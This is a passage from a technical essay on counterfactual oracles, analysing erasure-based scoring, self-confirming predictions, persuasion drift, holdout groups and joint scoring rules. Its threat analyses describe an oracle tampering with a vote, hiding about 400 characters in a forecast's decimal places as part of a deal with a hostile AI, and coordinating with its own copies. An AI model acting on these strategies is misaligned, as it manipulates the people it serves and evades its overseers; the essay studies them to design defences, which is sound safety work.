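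The scoring rule determines how the system would use any remaining influence. Under minus squared error, the oracle gains by making the vote predictable, whichever way it goes. Under the rule $2oF - o^2$, it gains most by making the vote unanimously in favour, since a guaranteed 99 votes in favour would score 9,801, compared with 3,600 for the honest forecast.

When the system predicts human verdicts, rewarding predictability favors uniform opinions. If 40% of pension customers would approve of a fund, the best prediction has an expected squared error of 0.24. That error falls to zero if everyone approves or everyone refuses. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the most predictable worlds may be those in which all humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. Using minus squared error as the score limits the gain, because the score cannot exceed zero.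 The system therefore can't gain more by controlling the outcome than the honest forecast's expected loss.

### One point gained and a thousand lost

Suppose a side action raises the oracle's score by 1 in unread worlds and costs people 1,000 in read worlds. The oracle might, for example, tamper with the assembly's voting system before the draw, so that the count matches its forecast. At an erasure rate of 1%, the action changes the oracle's expected reward by

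$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.01,$$

and, leaving aside any harm in unread worlds, changes what people can expect by

$$0.99 \times (-1{,}000) = -990.$$

The oracle does better by tampering, and would even if the harm to people were set at a million, because its calculation leaves out all losses in read worlds. A lower erasure rate reduces the oracle's gain from tampering but never makes it negative.

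The gain is small, though, so a small penalty can outweigh it. If a machine deducts more than 0.01 points whenever it detects this tampering, the oracle does better to leave the voting system alone. If the machine detects only one attempt in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.1. More generally, no influence over the vote can be worth more than 0.04 points per episode under minus squared error, so a reliable penalty of 0.05 would outweigh any such gain. A lower erasure rate reduces the penalty that designers need.

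The machine has to calculate the penalty before anyone reads the answer. If the penalty depended on later events, such as whether staff complained, the oracle could again gain by influencing its readers. A penalty also doesn't deter actions that the machine cannot detect.

### Acting as if nobody ever reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of neglect effective disbelief, and illustrate it with a coin toss. An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, even if it knows the coin is fair. It would accept a bet that wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. The oracle's side action is a similar bet. The oracle can have accurate beliefs and still act as though an unread world had a probability of 100% instead of 1%.

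Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a beneficial use of effective disbelief. Their concert robot gives out wristbands honestly if it earns reward only when staff check the visitor's ID, because it then acts as if staff always check. People lose little when the robot ignores the possibility that it is unsupervised, whereas a counterfactual oracle ignores nearly everything that happens.

For a pure predictor this does limited harm, since the neglect affects only its answer. The forecast for the company with an unread profit of 6 is 1.8 too low once people have read it, and readers can allow for that. A planner, however, acts on the neglect. Suppose the pension provider rewards its planner only in erased cases and lets it decide whether to run a helpline. Running the helpline lowers the score by 1 point per customer. It prevents a loss of 20 points for a customer who has read one of the assistant's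 messages and misunderstood what to do, and does nothing for a customer who has seen no message. If every reader needs this help, the helpline is worth $0.99 \times 20 - 1 = 18.8$ points per customer. The planner still closes it to avoid losing the 1 point. It would refuse any precaution that lowers the score even slightly and helps only people who read its messages.

To avoid this, designers can use erasure to define the preferences without letting it decide which consequences count. Let $u$ be the value of what happens, judged by customers' unread preferences. A planner paid only after erasures maximizes

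$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}(u \mid a, E),$$

whereas people need it to maximize

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}(u \mid a, E) + (1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}(u \mid a, \text{not } E).$$

The erased cases show what customers care about in both formulas, but the planner considers what happens to the other 99% only in the second. A planner satisfies the second formula if it scores its actions by predicted unread verdicts and those verdicts concern the actions' real consequences, including what happens to customers who read the messages.

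Rubi and Johannes distinguish two ways a predictor could come to ignore its readers. Its world model might include the fact that people read its answers, while its objective concerns only the case where they do not. Or its world model might falsely represent its answers as having no readers. Rubi and Johannes think the false world model would be safer, because a system is easier to keep from doing harm if its world model leaves out its ability to affect the real world. But a false world model is much harder to produce, because developers would have to find the relevant knowledge inside the model and remove it, or keep it out of the training data. Even then, the model might infer it from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions". Training on random erasures leads more naturally to an objective that concerns only unread answers.

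A predictor with this objective may still manipulate the unread world if it finds a way. Rubi and Johannes consider this better than manipulating the real world, but still dangerous. They argue that a counterfactual oracle is safe only to the extent that it is consequence-blind, meaning it ignores every connection between its choice of prediction and the world it predicts.

### A message from next week

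An answer can also bring something harmful out of the unread world even if the oracle only predicts accurately. A proposal by a commenter called cousin_it in *Contest* shows how. People commit in advance that if an erasure hides the oracle's answer, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle's task is to predict this message. In a read world, people immediately get a week of hindsight, which might include scientific results, the locations of disasters or winning lottery numbers.

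The same commenter pointed out that if a hostile AI takes over during that week in the unread world, it can write the message itself. An accurate oracle will then predict the AI's message, and people in the read world will receive it believing it is their own.

How much a hostile AI can influence the oracle's answer depends on the form of the answer. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such an AI controls the outcome. If the question is the number of votes in favour, the AI can choose anything from 0 to 99, but the oracle reports an average over all the possibilities. An honest forecast that would otherwise be 60 therefore stays between 59.4 and 60.4. Similarly, a predicted approval rate of 40% stays between 39.6% and 40.6%. A yes-or-no verdict gives the AI little room to influence the answer, which is a good reason to build a value target from many such verdicts.

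Text answers have no such protection. If the oracle draws a message at random from those it considers possible, people receive the AI's complete text 1% of the time. Asking for the single most likely message may be worse. People could word their advice in billions of ways, so each wording is unlikely. A hostile AI could choose one predictable text, giving it a probability of nearly 1% and making it the most likely message.

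One contest entry tries to make text safer with differential privacy, a method that lets people query a database while limiting how much any one record can affect the answers. The oracle produces 100 possible messages that nobody reads. A program answers a question about the whole collection and adds enough random noise that changing one message alters the probability of any reply by at most about 1%. If a hostile AI wrote ten of the messages, it could change these probabilities by only about 10%. Another commenter objected that this rules out most of the questions that make the proposal attractive. People could learn roughly how many messages sound panicked, but they could not read a scientific paper.

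Another entrant proposed having an oracle predict a committee's recommendations and a machine carry them out. Those recommendations are open to the same attack, as is any value target defined as what people would write after thinking for longer. The longer they think, the more time there is for something else to take over the writing.

### Paying in one world to gain in another

A hostile AI that has taken over the unread world gains nothing there by writing the message, because nobody in that world will receive it, and writing it uses some resources. The benefit goes to whatever people in the read world build by following the message's instructions. The attack therefore requires an AI that will give up resources in its own world to benefit a world that, from its point of view, did not happen.

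Decision theorists study this kind of choice in a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, you can expect to gain from being someone who pays, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses you $100. An AI that considers only what its action will cause from now on refuses to pay, and for the same reason it doesn't write the message. An AI that follows whichever policy would have been best before the toss pays, and may write the message too.

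The low erasure rate makes the bargain favorable to such an AI. It loses in the 1% of cases where an erasure occurs and gains in the other 99%, so giving up one unit is worthwhile if the message gains it slightly more than 0.01 units in the read world.

One version of the danger can arise without such an AI. *Contest* considers an oracle with no limit on length, for which people could "just send the whole internet". The copy would include any hostile software in circulation at the time, even if nothing had deliberately put it there.

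The hostile AI could also offer the oracle a deal. After an erasure, the AI opens the store, reads the forecast of the vote and makes the result match, but only if the forecast contains a message that helps people build a similar AI sooner. This breaks the usual derivation's assumption that the vote has the same expected value whatever the stored answer is. Even an oracle that reasons only about ordinary cause and effect then has a reason to include the message.

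If the oracle gives such an AI a probability $q$, a forecast that contains the message and misses the best one by $d$ votes beats the honest forecast when

$$(1 - q)(4 + d^2) < 4.$$

For $q$ = 1%, the oracle would accept an error of up to 0.2 votes. A forecast with a thousand decimal places could contain about 400 hidden characters within that margin. If a machine rounds the forecast to a whole number of votes before people read it, the oracle can at most choose between two neighbouring numbers. The deal also turns a small risk into a large one, because an oracle that samples messages passes on the AI's text 1% of the time, while one that accepts the deal includes it every time.

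Threats could be more effective than rewards. If the AI punished honest forecasts by setting the vote to 0, the score would be −3,600, and the oracle would accept an error of about 6 votes to avoid a 1% chance of that score. Designers can reduce that error to about 1 vote by giving no score below −100. They can also have the grader cancel the episode if it detects a takeover, so that neither promises nor threats affect the score. A cancelled episode should get the lowest possible score rather than zero, because zero is a perfect score under minus squared error.

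### Chains of messages

A prediction a week ahead exposes people to whatever might arise within that week. They may be tempted to look further ahead by having each message include the next one. The people who write next week's message would already have read an answer about the week after, which would contain an answer about the week after that. If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising in any given week, a chain of 52 messages raises the chance that people are exposed to one from 1% to 41%.

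Each link needs an AI that can take over and influence an oracle's score before that oracle's episode ends. A chain can make a hostile AI arrive earlier, but it can't produce one if none would ever have arisen. The chain also breaks at any date that no oracle's predictions cover.

The first precaution cousin_it suggested was to use only short-range oracles, and never to use one while another's prediction period is still running. This would require worldwide coordination. People would also have to keep following the rule, even though longer and overlapping predictions would tempt them with more power.

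A later suggestion in the same discussion is much less restrictive. Whenever an oracle that predicts $N$ days ahead has an erasure, people stop using oracles for $N$ days, but at other times they can use them as often as they like. If people in the unread world consult no oracle for the next week, their message cannot contain information from later weeks. Pausing in the 1% of cases with an erasure therefore protects the answers that people read in the other 99%.

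With one question a day, a 1% erasure rate and a pause of seven days, people would lose about 6.5% of their days. With ten questions a day and a separate draw for each, they would lose about 40%. Using one draw for all of a day's questions brings the loss back to 6.5%, but also makes influence over that draw more valuable.

Erasure insurance would help people keep to the pause, because a company that had just lost its answer would otherwise be under pressure to consult another oracle. If advice is worth £10,000 a day, a week without it costs £70,000, and fair cover costs £700 for each draw.

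The pause does not protect against a hostile AI that arises within the first week. In the discussion, cousin_it first concluded that people shouldn't use oracles with long answers at all, but later conceded that the pause is a big improvement. Another commenter called the original conclusion too categorical, since such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. The figures above support this milder view for an oracle that only samples messages. If a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising in any week, a single one-week message adds at most about another 1%. The figures don't support it for an oracle that would accept a deal, because its message could put people at risk even if the chance of a hostile AI had otherwise been tiny.

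### Copies that reason alike

Two oracles could make a similar deal without waiting for a hostile AI to arise. If their erasures are drawn separately, people will probably still read the second oracle's answer when the first one's is erased. If the second answer contains the design of an AI that rewards the first oracle, the first oracle gains, and it can do the same for the second when the second's answer is erased. This AI doesn't need an unusual decision theory, because the oracle that designs it can make rewarding the other oracle one of the AI's goals.

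Suppose that including the design lowers an oracle's accuracy by 0.1 votes, and that a design has a 10% chance of working if people read it. The table shows the first oracle's expected score after its own answer is erased, if the resulting AI rewards only oracles that took part.

| | Second oracle is honest | Second oracle includes a design |
|---|---|---|
| First oracle is honest | −4 | −4 |
| First oracle includes a design | −4.01 | −3.61 |

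Neither oracle gains by including a design if the other is honest, but both do better if both include one. An oracle that follows causal decision theory counts only the effects of its own answer and treats the other oracle's choice as fixed, so it is honest if it expects the other to be. But two copies of the same program are likely to reach the same decision. An oracle that accounts for this compares −4 if both are honest with −3.61 if both include a design, and includes the design. The same reasoning applies to separate runs of one oracle, and an entrant in *Contest* worried that these runs might cooperate to make people easier to predict.

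Causal decision theory is therefore only a partial defence. If the first oracle can tell that the second is committed to including a design, purely causal reasoning will lead it to include one too. Rubi and Johannes therefore ask for a consequence-blind oracle, which reasons causally and also ignores its influence on other agents, without whom a prediction cannot affect the world. They add that such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and that nobody yet knows how to train one.

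A single draw for both oracles would remove the basis for the trade, because people would read neither answer whenever either oracle earned a score. This works only if the oracles believe that they share a draw and that no others exist.

Designers could also change how an oracle reasons about its copies. The oracle would assume that every copy of itself gives a blank answer, work out how other systems would respond, and then choose its own answer with those responses held fixed. In the table, the second oracle has no reason to include a design if the first one's answer is blank, so the first oracle does best by answering honestly. The method fails against an oracle that includes a design no matter what. It would also be a poor way to make decisions in general, because an agent using it would act against its own copies even when cooperation would benefit them both, and would have reason to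 replace itself with a successor that reasoned differently. These flaws may be tolerable in a system that gives one answer and shuts down, but they would be serious in a planner that keeps running.

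## Removing influence from earlier answers and other AI systems

An erasure hides one answer from one person on one occasion. It does not undo the effects of answers the person read earlier or hide what other AI systems tell them. If any of these have changed the person's preferences, the preferences recorded in the erased case will reflect that change.

### Preferences that last

Suppose 20% of the pension provider's customers would choose the new fund if they had never used its assistant. The assistant's messages lean slightly towards the fund, and each message that customers read closes 5% of the gap between their current support and full support. After $n$ messages, support is

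$$s_n = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.95^n.$$

| Messages read so far | Support if the next message is erased | Support if customers read it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| 20 | 71% | 73% | 1.4 points |
| 54 | 95% | 95% | 0.3 points |

The erased cases measure support correctly each time. After 20 messages, 71% of customers would approve without seeing the 21st. Erasing 1% of messages barely slows the drift, because customers still see 99 of every 100.

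The last column shows that the difference between read and unread verdicts can be a misleading measure of influence. The difference shrinks from 4 points to 0.3 while the total shift grows from 0 to 75 points, so a provider that tracked only the difference would conclude that its assistant was becoming less persuasive.

If $h$ stands for everything a customer has read before, the target learned from erased cases is

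$$\mathbb{E}(V \mid E) = \sum_h P(h)\,\mathbb{E}(V \mid E, h).$$

The random draw makes the verdict independent of today's answer, but $P(h)$ still depends on how the assistant behaved earlier, so two assistants that behaved differently would end up with different targets. Under Armstrong and colleagues' test, the target is therefore riggable over many episodes.

Earlier answers can also reveal an erased answer. Rubi and Johannes expect that people who want an answer will rephrase the question or split it into parts. Answers to different questions may also be logically connected. A customer whose message about the new fund is missing may have read the assistant's opinion of a nearly identical fund the day before. To prevent this, the provider would have to withhold everything on the topic.

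### Systems that look ahead

The assistant in this example may have no incentive to influence anyone. Its messages might lean towards the fund only because the marketing material in its training data did. If it is myopic, it gains nothing from the drift, since today's support depends on messages it has already sent. But its messages can still influence people, and a value target must be free of both the incentive and the influence.

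A system that cares about later episodes does have an incentive to influence them. Suppose the assistant publishes forecasts of how many customers want the fund, and each forecast moves support 5% of the way towards the published figure. If support is at 20%, an honest forecast leaves it there. A forecast of 0% is wrong at first, but if the assistant keeps repeating it, support falls and the forecast becomes nearly true. The table uses minus the squared error as the score. The totals cover 100 answers at an erasure rate of 1%, so the grader scores one of them on average.

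| Forecast | Expected score if the first answer is erased | Expected total over 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Honest (20%) | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Always 0% | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Always 100% | −0.80 | −0.16 |

A myopic system gives the honest forecast, but one that adds up its scores over at least 11 answers does better by announcing that nobody wants the fund. This is again a self-confirming prediction, now spread over several episodes. Unanimous approval would be just as easy to predict, but the system chooses refusal because customers started closer to it.

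Rubi and Johannes describe other ways a far-sighted oracle can gain. An oracle that maximizes its total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimizes its total error benefits when people stop asking. Either can use the unscored answers that people read to bring about the outcome that benefits it.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a similar incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented users' tastes as points on a circle. Users in two regions of the circle chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained on long-term engagement moved users strongly into one of these regions, and a myopic one moved them the same way, but less. Users who saw random recommendations drifted towards the other region.

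The researchers then valued the items that users picked in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
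| Long-term, trained on all three measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender is the best of the three when judged by users' current preferences, but worthless when judged by the preferences they started with. The myopic recommender avoids the worst of this, but it still shifts tastes a good deal, so myopia alone does not keep the target free of the system's influence. The researchers designed the simulation to reward manipulation, so we can learn little from it about how often real recommenders manipulate people.

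### How far AI systems move opinions

Whether 5% per message is realistic depends on the kind of message. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, the second was an ordinary chatbot, and the third was ordinary until it held one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

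In the model above, one message moves support by 4 points at first, and six messages move it by 21. The model therefore greatly overstates the effect of passing remarks, but is about right for direct advice if an open conversation counts as a handful of messages. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people into an openly persuasive conversation. That is less reassuring for a pension assistant, because its customers come to it for advice on the same subject they will give a verdict on.

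Much of an AI's persuasive effect fades over time. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain, and a third in the United States. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with an AI about British policy, typically 14 minutes long, moved people's opinions by 12.9 points. A median of ten months later, 1.9 points remained. In a separate experiment, an AI persuaded people to give more to charity, but about four and a half months later the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision.

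Fading limits the drift, and the limit depends on how often people use the system. Suppose half of any shift disappears within four weeks. If customers read one message a week, support in the erased cases eventually reaches about 37%, compared with 20% without the assistant. If they read one a day, it reaches about 73%. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise note that the real-world consequences may depend on how often people talk to AI.

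The two sets of follow-ups also suggest that the effect on opinions doesn't fade at a steady rate. If half of it disappeared every month, only a thousandth would be left after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found about a seventh. The experiments differ too much for a precise comparison, but a builder should expect some of the influence to last much longer than the first month's fading would suggest.

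### Two oracles that read each other's influence

Other AI systems cause a similar problem within a single episode. If people ask a second oracle after an erasure, the first one predicts $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1)$, the outcome when only its own answer is hidden. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that people want to know $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the outcome when both answers are hidden.

Suppose that a price would be 10 if nobody read any forecast, and that it rises by 0.3 times each forecast people read. One oracle alone should answer 10. If people turn to a second oracle after an erasure, and the second answer has its own 1% chance of erasure, the second oracle should still answer 10, because it scores only when both answers are hidden. But the first one now expects people to read that answer 99% of the time, so its best answer is

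$$10 + 0.3 \times 0.99 \times 10 = 12.97.$$

People read the first oracle's answer 99% of the time, so the rarely used backup distorts nearly every answer they get. Adding a third oracle as a backup to the second raises the first oracle's answer to 13.88.

Two firms can cause the same distortion without breaking any rule of their own. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that nobody will read its own answer but that people will read the other's. With independent draws at a rate of 1%, the two answers $o_1$ and $o_2$ satisfy

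$$o_1 = 10 + 0.297\,o_2, \qquad o_2 = 10 + 0.297\,o_1,$$

so both are $10/0.703$, or about 14.2. A single oracle that simply looked for a self-confirming prediction would answer $10/0.7$, or about 14.3. Adding a competitor has cancelled almost all of the benefit of erasure.

If both firms use the same draw, people read neither answer after an erasure, and both oracles answer 10.

| Oracles | Each answer | Price once people read all of them |
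|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 13 |
| Two, shared draw | 10 | 16 |
| Two, independent draws | 14.2 | 18.5 |
| Three, independent draws | 24.6 | 32.2 |
| Four, independent draws | 91.7 | 120.1 |

With five independent oracles, repeated retraining would push the answers up without limit. This assumes that each forecast adds to the effect of the others. If people instead responded to the average of the forecasts they read, the answers would stay near 14.3 however many oracles there were.

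This example has only one pair of consistent answers, but the bank run discussed at the start has three self-confirming forecasts. If one oracle predicts a 90% probability of a run, the other scores best by predicting the same. Their forecasts could together help cause a run, even though neither oracle has an incentive to cause one and neither can improve its score by changing its own forecast.

For a value target, the influence can also come from an AI system that is not an oracle. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If the pension assistant's message does not arrive, a customer can paste the leaflet into one of these chatbots and ask what to do.

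### Sharing draws and pausing

The obvious remedy is a shared draw. For pensions, a neutral body could choose customers at random and send every advice provider the same list, so that they all withhold their messages from the same person in the same period. The providers would have to match their customer records, which raises privacy problems. Any firm that didn't take part could take on the customers the others had turned away.

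Partial coverage helps in proportion. If $c$ is the probability that people read the other oracle's answer after an erasure, each oracle in the two-firm example answers

$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.3c}.$$

A scheme that hides the other answer half the time gives 11.8, and one that hides it 90% of the time gives 10.3. Two firms with independent draws could also reach 11.8, but only by erasing half of their answers.

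People are more likely to accept an erasure if they get something in place of the answer. Rubi and Johannes suggest replacing the oracle, in the counterfactual, with a much simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then predicts what happens when people read the simple forecast. People have less reason to look for another system, but the influence of the simple forecast becomes part of the target. In the price example, if both firms showed a standard forecast of 10 after a shared erasure, both oracles would answer 16. The pension provider's leaflet works the same way.

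A shared draw does not remove the influence of earlier answers, so people also need a pause before they give their verdict. Suppose reading 20 messages has raised a customer's chance of approving from 20% to 71%. If a seventh of that shift remains after ten months, as in the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, a customer who avoids the assistant for that long will have about a 27% chance of approving. After a pause of one month, with half of the shift remaining, the chance would be about 46%.

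With one message a week and an erasure rate of 1%, a ten-month pause after every erasure would leave customers without the assistant about 30% of the time. At a rate of 0.1%, this falls to 4%. Fewer, longer erasures therefore work better, and the logical end point is to withhold the assistant from some people altogether instead of erasing individual answers.

### Keeping some people unexposed

Medical researchers have already studied this arrangement, because acting on a risk score tends to change the outcomes used to check its accuracy. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Doctors use a score to decide who should take aspirin, which lowers the risk. If researchers later refit the score to the results, the new score underestimates the risk for women the old one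 marked as high-risk, because many of them took aspirin.

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested leaving a random group of patients without a score, treating them according to ordinary best practice, and fitting the next score to their data. Patients who received a score but no treatment cannot replace this group, because the score influenced the decision not to treat them. Similarly, customers who ignored the assistant's advice still read it, so they do not count as unexposed.

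Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how many people to hold out. If the population is $N$, the held-out group is $n$, each held-out person loses $k_1$, and each of the others loses $k_2(n)$ because the score is imperfect, the total cost is

$$\ell(n) = k_1 n + k_2(n)\,(N - n).$$

A larger group increases its members' total loss but gives everyone else a better score. Suppose the pension provider has 10,000 customers, $k_1$ is 1 and $k_2(n)$ is $1/n$. The best group then has 100 people, and the total loss is 199. If someone held out for ten months loses ten times as much as someone who misses a single message, the best group shrinks to about 32 people and the total loss rises to about 630, just over three times the loss with single erasures.

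Under the paper's assumptions, if the population grows a thousandfold, the method's total cost needs to grow only about a hundredfold, as long as researchers choose the size of the group and the timing of updates well. If they never update the score, or refit it to patients whose treatment it has influenced, the total cost grows at least as fast as the population.

The method also requires that the system not affect held-out people. Doctors may learn from the scores which kinds of patients are at risk and apply this knowledge to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, which is called cluster randomisation. They add that lasting changes in doctors' behaviour are not a serious concern, because the next score can treat them as part of how the world has changed. That makes sense for a medical score, which should predict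 what happens under current practice, but it does not work for a value target, whose purpose is to exclude changes that the system caused.

Customers also talk to each other, so the provider might have to hold out whole towns or workplaces. This makes the results less precise, because neighbours tend to agree. Suppose the provider holds out ten towns with 100 customers each, and 5% of the variation in verdicts is between towns. The 1,000 customers then provide about as much information as 168 customers chosen independently.

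Withholding a useful system from people also raises ethical questions, which *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines in terms of beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that having no hold-out set can be unethical, because everyone then gets worse predictions. They accept that this argument fails where it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, and they consider a hold-out set easier to justify for tooth decay than for life-threatening illness. For a value target, the provider could ask for volunteers and hold out a random half of them. Comparing the two halves would be fair, but people who volunteer to live without AI advice may not have typical preferences.

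The length of membership also involves a trade-off. Rotating membership brings in people affected by everything they have read, but permanent members become less and less like the people whose preferences they represent, because they miss good information as well as persuasion. The provider could hold out random groups for different lengths of time and compare their verdicts. If support is lower in the one-year group than in the six-month group, six months is too short. Each group would need about 570 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 27% to 20%.

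Even a permanent group lives in a society that AI has changed. Its members read newspapers and have friends who use the assistant, and the fund's price reflects what other customers chose. No practical experiment can remove these effects. A target that excludes them has to refer to a world without any AI, and someone would have to model that world.

Carroll and colleagues use a model from the start, so they do not need to hold out any users. They train it on records of users' past choices under several recommenders, then use it to estimate how preferences would develop under a new one, including one that recommends at random. In their simulation, the estimates were sometimes quite inaccurate but still ranked the recommenders correctly. The method requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices, and records varied enough to show the effects of different recommenders. Random recommendations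 are also only a rough approximation of having no recommender. A small held-out group would help check the model in the cases that both cover.

### Scoring predictors against each other

The remedies so far try to reduce influence. Another approach is to remove what a system gains from influence, including what a far-sighted system gains when opinions become easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) does this by making two or more predictors compete.

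Hudson's example is a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. A predictor that gives a single number for this patient scores best by predicting exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and the risk is 90%, so the prediction is 20 points too low. Any higher prediction would lead to extra care and a much larger error.

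The hospital could instead ask for two predictions, one for each course of action, and choose the action with the lower predicted risk of death. Accurate predictions would be 90% without the care and 20% with it, so the hospital would provide the care. But the hospital scores only the prediction for the action it takes, and the expected squared error is lower without the care (0.09) than with it (0.16). The predictor can therefore get a better score by predicting a risk above 90% with the care, which leads the hospital to withhold it.

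Under joint scoring, each of $n$ predictors gets its own score minus the average score of the others:

$$S_i = s(p_i, q) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s(p_j, q),$$

where $s$ is a strictly proper scoring rule, $p_i$ is the prediction for the action taken and $q$ is the true probability. If two predictors are both honest, each gets zero whichever action the hospital takes, so neither gains from steering it towards the more predictable one.

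Suppose one predictor claims that the risk with care is 95%, while the other honestly reports 20%. If the hospital uses the most favourable prediction for each action, it still provides the care. The dishonest predictor's error is larger by $0.75^2$, so it scores −0.56 and the other scores 0.56. A falsely favourable prediction also fails, because the hospital acts on it and the outcome reveals the error.

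Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under these rules, and that in every equilibrium the hospital chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring makes that possible. In a small experiment with eight actions and eight outcomes, neural networks trained without competition learned to steer a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. Networks trained with joint scoring did not learn to do this, and joint scoring also reduced steering in networks that had already learned it.

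For the pension provider, two predictors could each forecast a customer's verdict after the leaflet alone and after the assistant's message. If customers' opinions become more uniform, both predictors become more accurate by the same amount, so neither gains. The two also cannot gain jointly from the kind of deal copies of an oracle might make, because their scores always add up to zero. With three predictors, two could still combine against the third.

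The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If one predictor understands young customers better than its rival, it gains when the provider asks more questions about young customers, so a far-sighted predictor could try to make that happen. In Hudson's experiment, predictors with slightly different information still avoided steering. This is encouraging, but the predictors were two versions of the same network.

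The list of actions also has to be detailed. Hudson gives the example of someone who asks for predictions about several restaurants without specifying what they would order, so a predictor could influence their choice of dish. "Send a message" is similarly vague, and the predictors would need to see the exact text.

Joint scoring doesn't fully replace erasure, because it gives only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. If the provider always sends the message, no outcome tests the forecast for the leaflet alone. Hudson shows that, under certain conditions on how the choice is made, the incentive becomes strict for any action taken with positive probability. To make it strict for the leaflet alone, the provider would have to send only the leaflet to some randomly chosen customers, which amounts to an erasure event.

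The competition also does not make the customers any less exposed to influence. After customers have read 20 messages that favour the new fund, two honest predictors would both forecast 71% approval for the leaflet alone. To learn that approval was once 20%, the provider still needs people who did not read the messages.

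## Training a model on erased cases and judging what it learned

The reward $I_E\,S(V, o)$ determines which prediction of a verdict scores best, but it does not guarantee that training will produce a model that tries to give that prediction. Training adjusts a model after each scored case, and models with quite different aims can earn the same scores. So the reward needs to be accompanied by a training procedure and ways to find out what kind of model that procedure has produced.

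### A recipe in standard machine learning

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the oracle design in standard machine learning terms, and its title names most of the method. In supervised learning, a model learns from questions paired with correct answers, called labels. Online learning means the model keeps learning while people use it. Dai also requires that the oracle have no influence on the labels. The procedure for the pension provider is as follows.

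1. The model reads a customer's file and outputs a probability $o$ that the customer will approve of the new fund. A protected store holds this prediction and everything the assistant has written to the customer.
2. A random draw selects 1% of cases for training. These are the erasures.
3. In a selected case, the customer decides using only the leaflet, and the form supplies the label $V$. A program calculates $(V - o)^2$ and adjusts the model slightly in the direction that reduces this error.
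4. In all other cases, the store releases its contents and the model stays as it is.

Whoever produces the label may see the question, and only the model's output has to stay hidden.

Dai considers this safer than reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and learns from the rewards they earn, and so may discover outputs that raise its reward by changing the world or the grader. Supervised training treats the label as a fixed number. Hiding the output matters just as much, because supervised training on labels from cases where someone read the output would still lead to self-confirming predictions, as repeated retraining would for the 26 imaginary companies.

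The provider could also train on decisions that customers made before it had an assistant, but Rubi and Johannes point out that this may produce a different model. Nobody had read a prediction in those cases, so the records fit a model that forecasts what will really happen just as well as one that forecasts what would happen without readers. Under random erasure, a customer will probably read the model's answer. If 40% of customers approve unaided and 90% approve after reading the pitch, a model that forecasts what will really happen would output 89.5%. Its expected error in erased cases would be 0.485, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 40%, and training would correct it.

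### What the random draw guarantees

On Arbital, Christiano gives the main argument for choosing training cases this way. Any case may be drawn for training, but only after the model has answered. If the model cannot predict the draw, there can be no noticeable difference between the cases it trains on and those in which people use it. A model that behaves well in training must therefore also behave well in use.

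To make this precise, let $x$ be everything the model can observe before it answers. The draw is independent of $x$ and of the output $o$, so

$$P(x, o \mid E) = P(x, o \mid \text{not } E).$$

It is also independent of $V_0$, the verdict that the customer would give unaided. For any measure of error $L$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big(L(o, V_0) \mid \text{not } E\big) = \mathbb{E}\big(L(o, V_0) \mid E\big).$$

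Nobody can measure the left side directly, because customers who read the message never give their unaided verdict. The right side is the average error in erased cases, which the provider can measure. With 100,000 customers and an erasure rate of 1%, the provider can use the 1,000 erased cases to estimate how well the 99,000 published predictions match the verdicts those customers would have given unaided.

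This guarantee is about averages, so it does not rule out rare failures. If none of 1,000 erased outputs is seriously wrong, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows about 300 bad outputs among those that people read. A model that misbehaves only on one particular day might easily go undetected.

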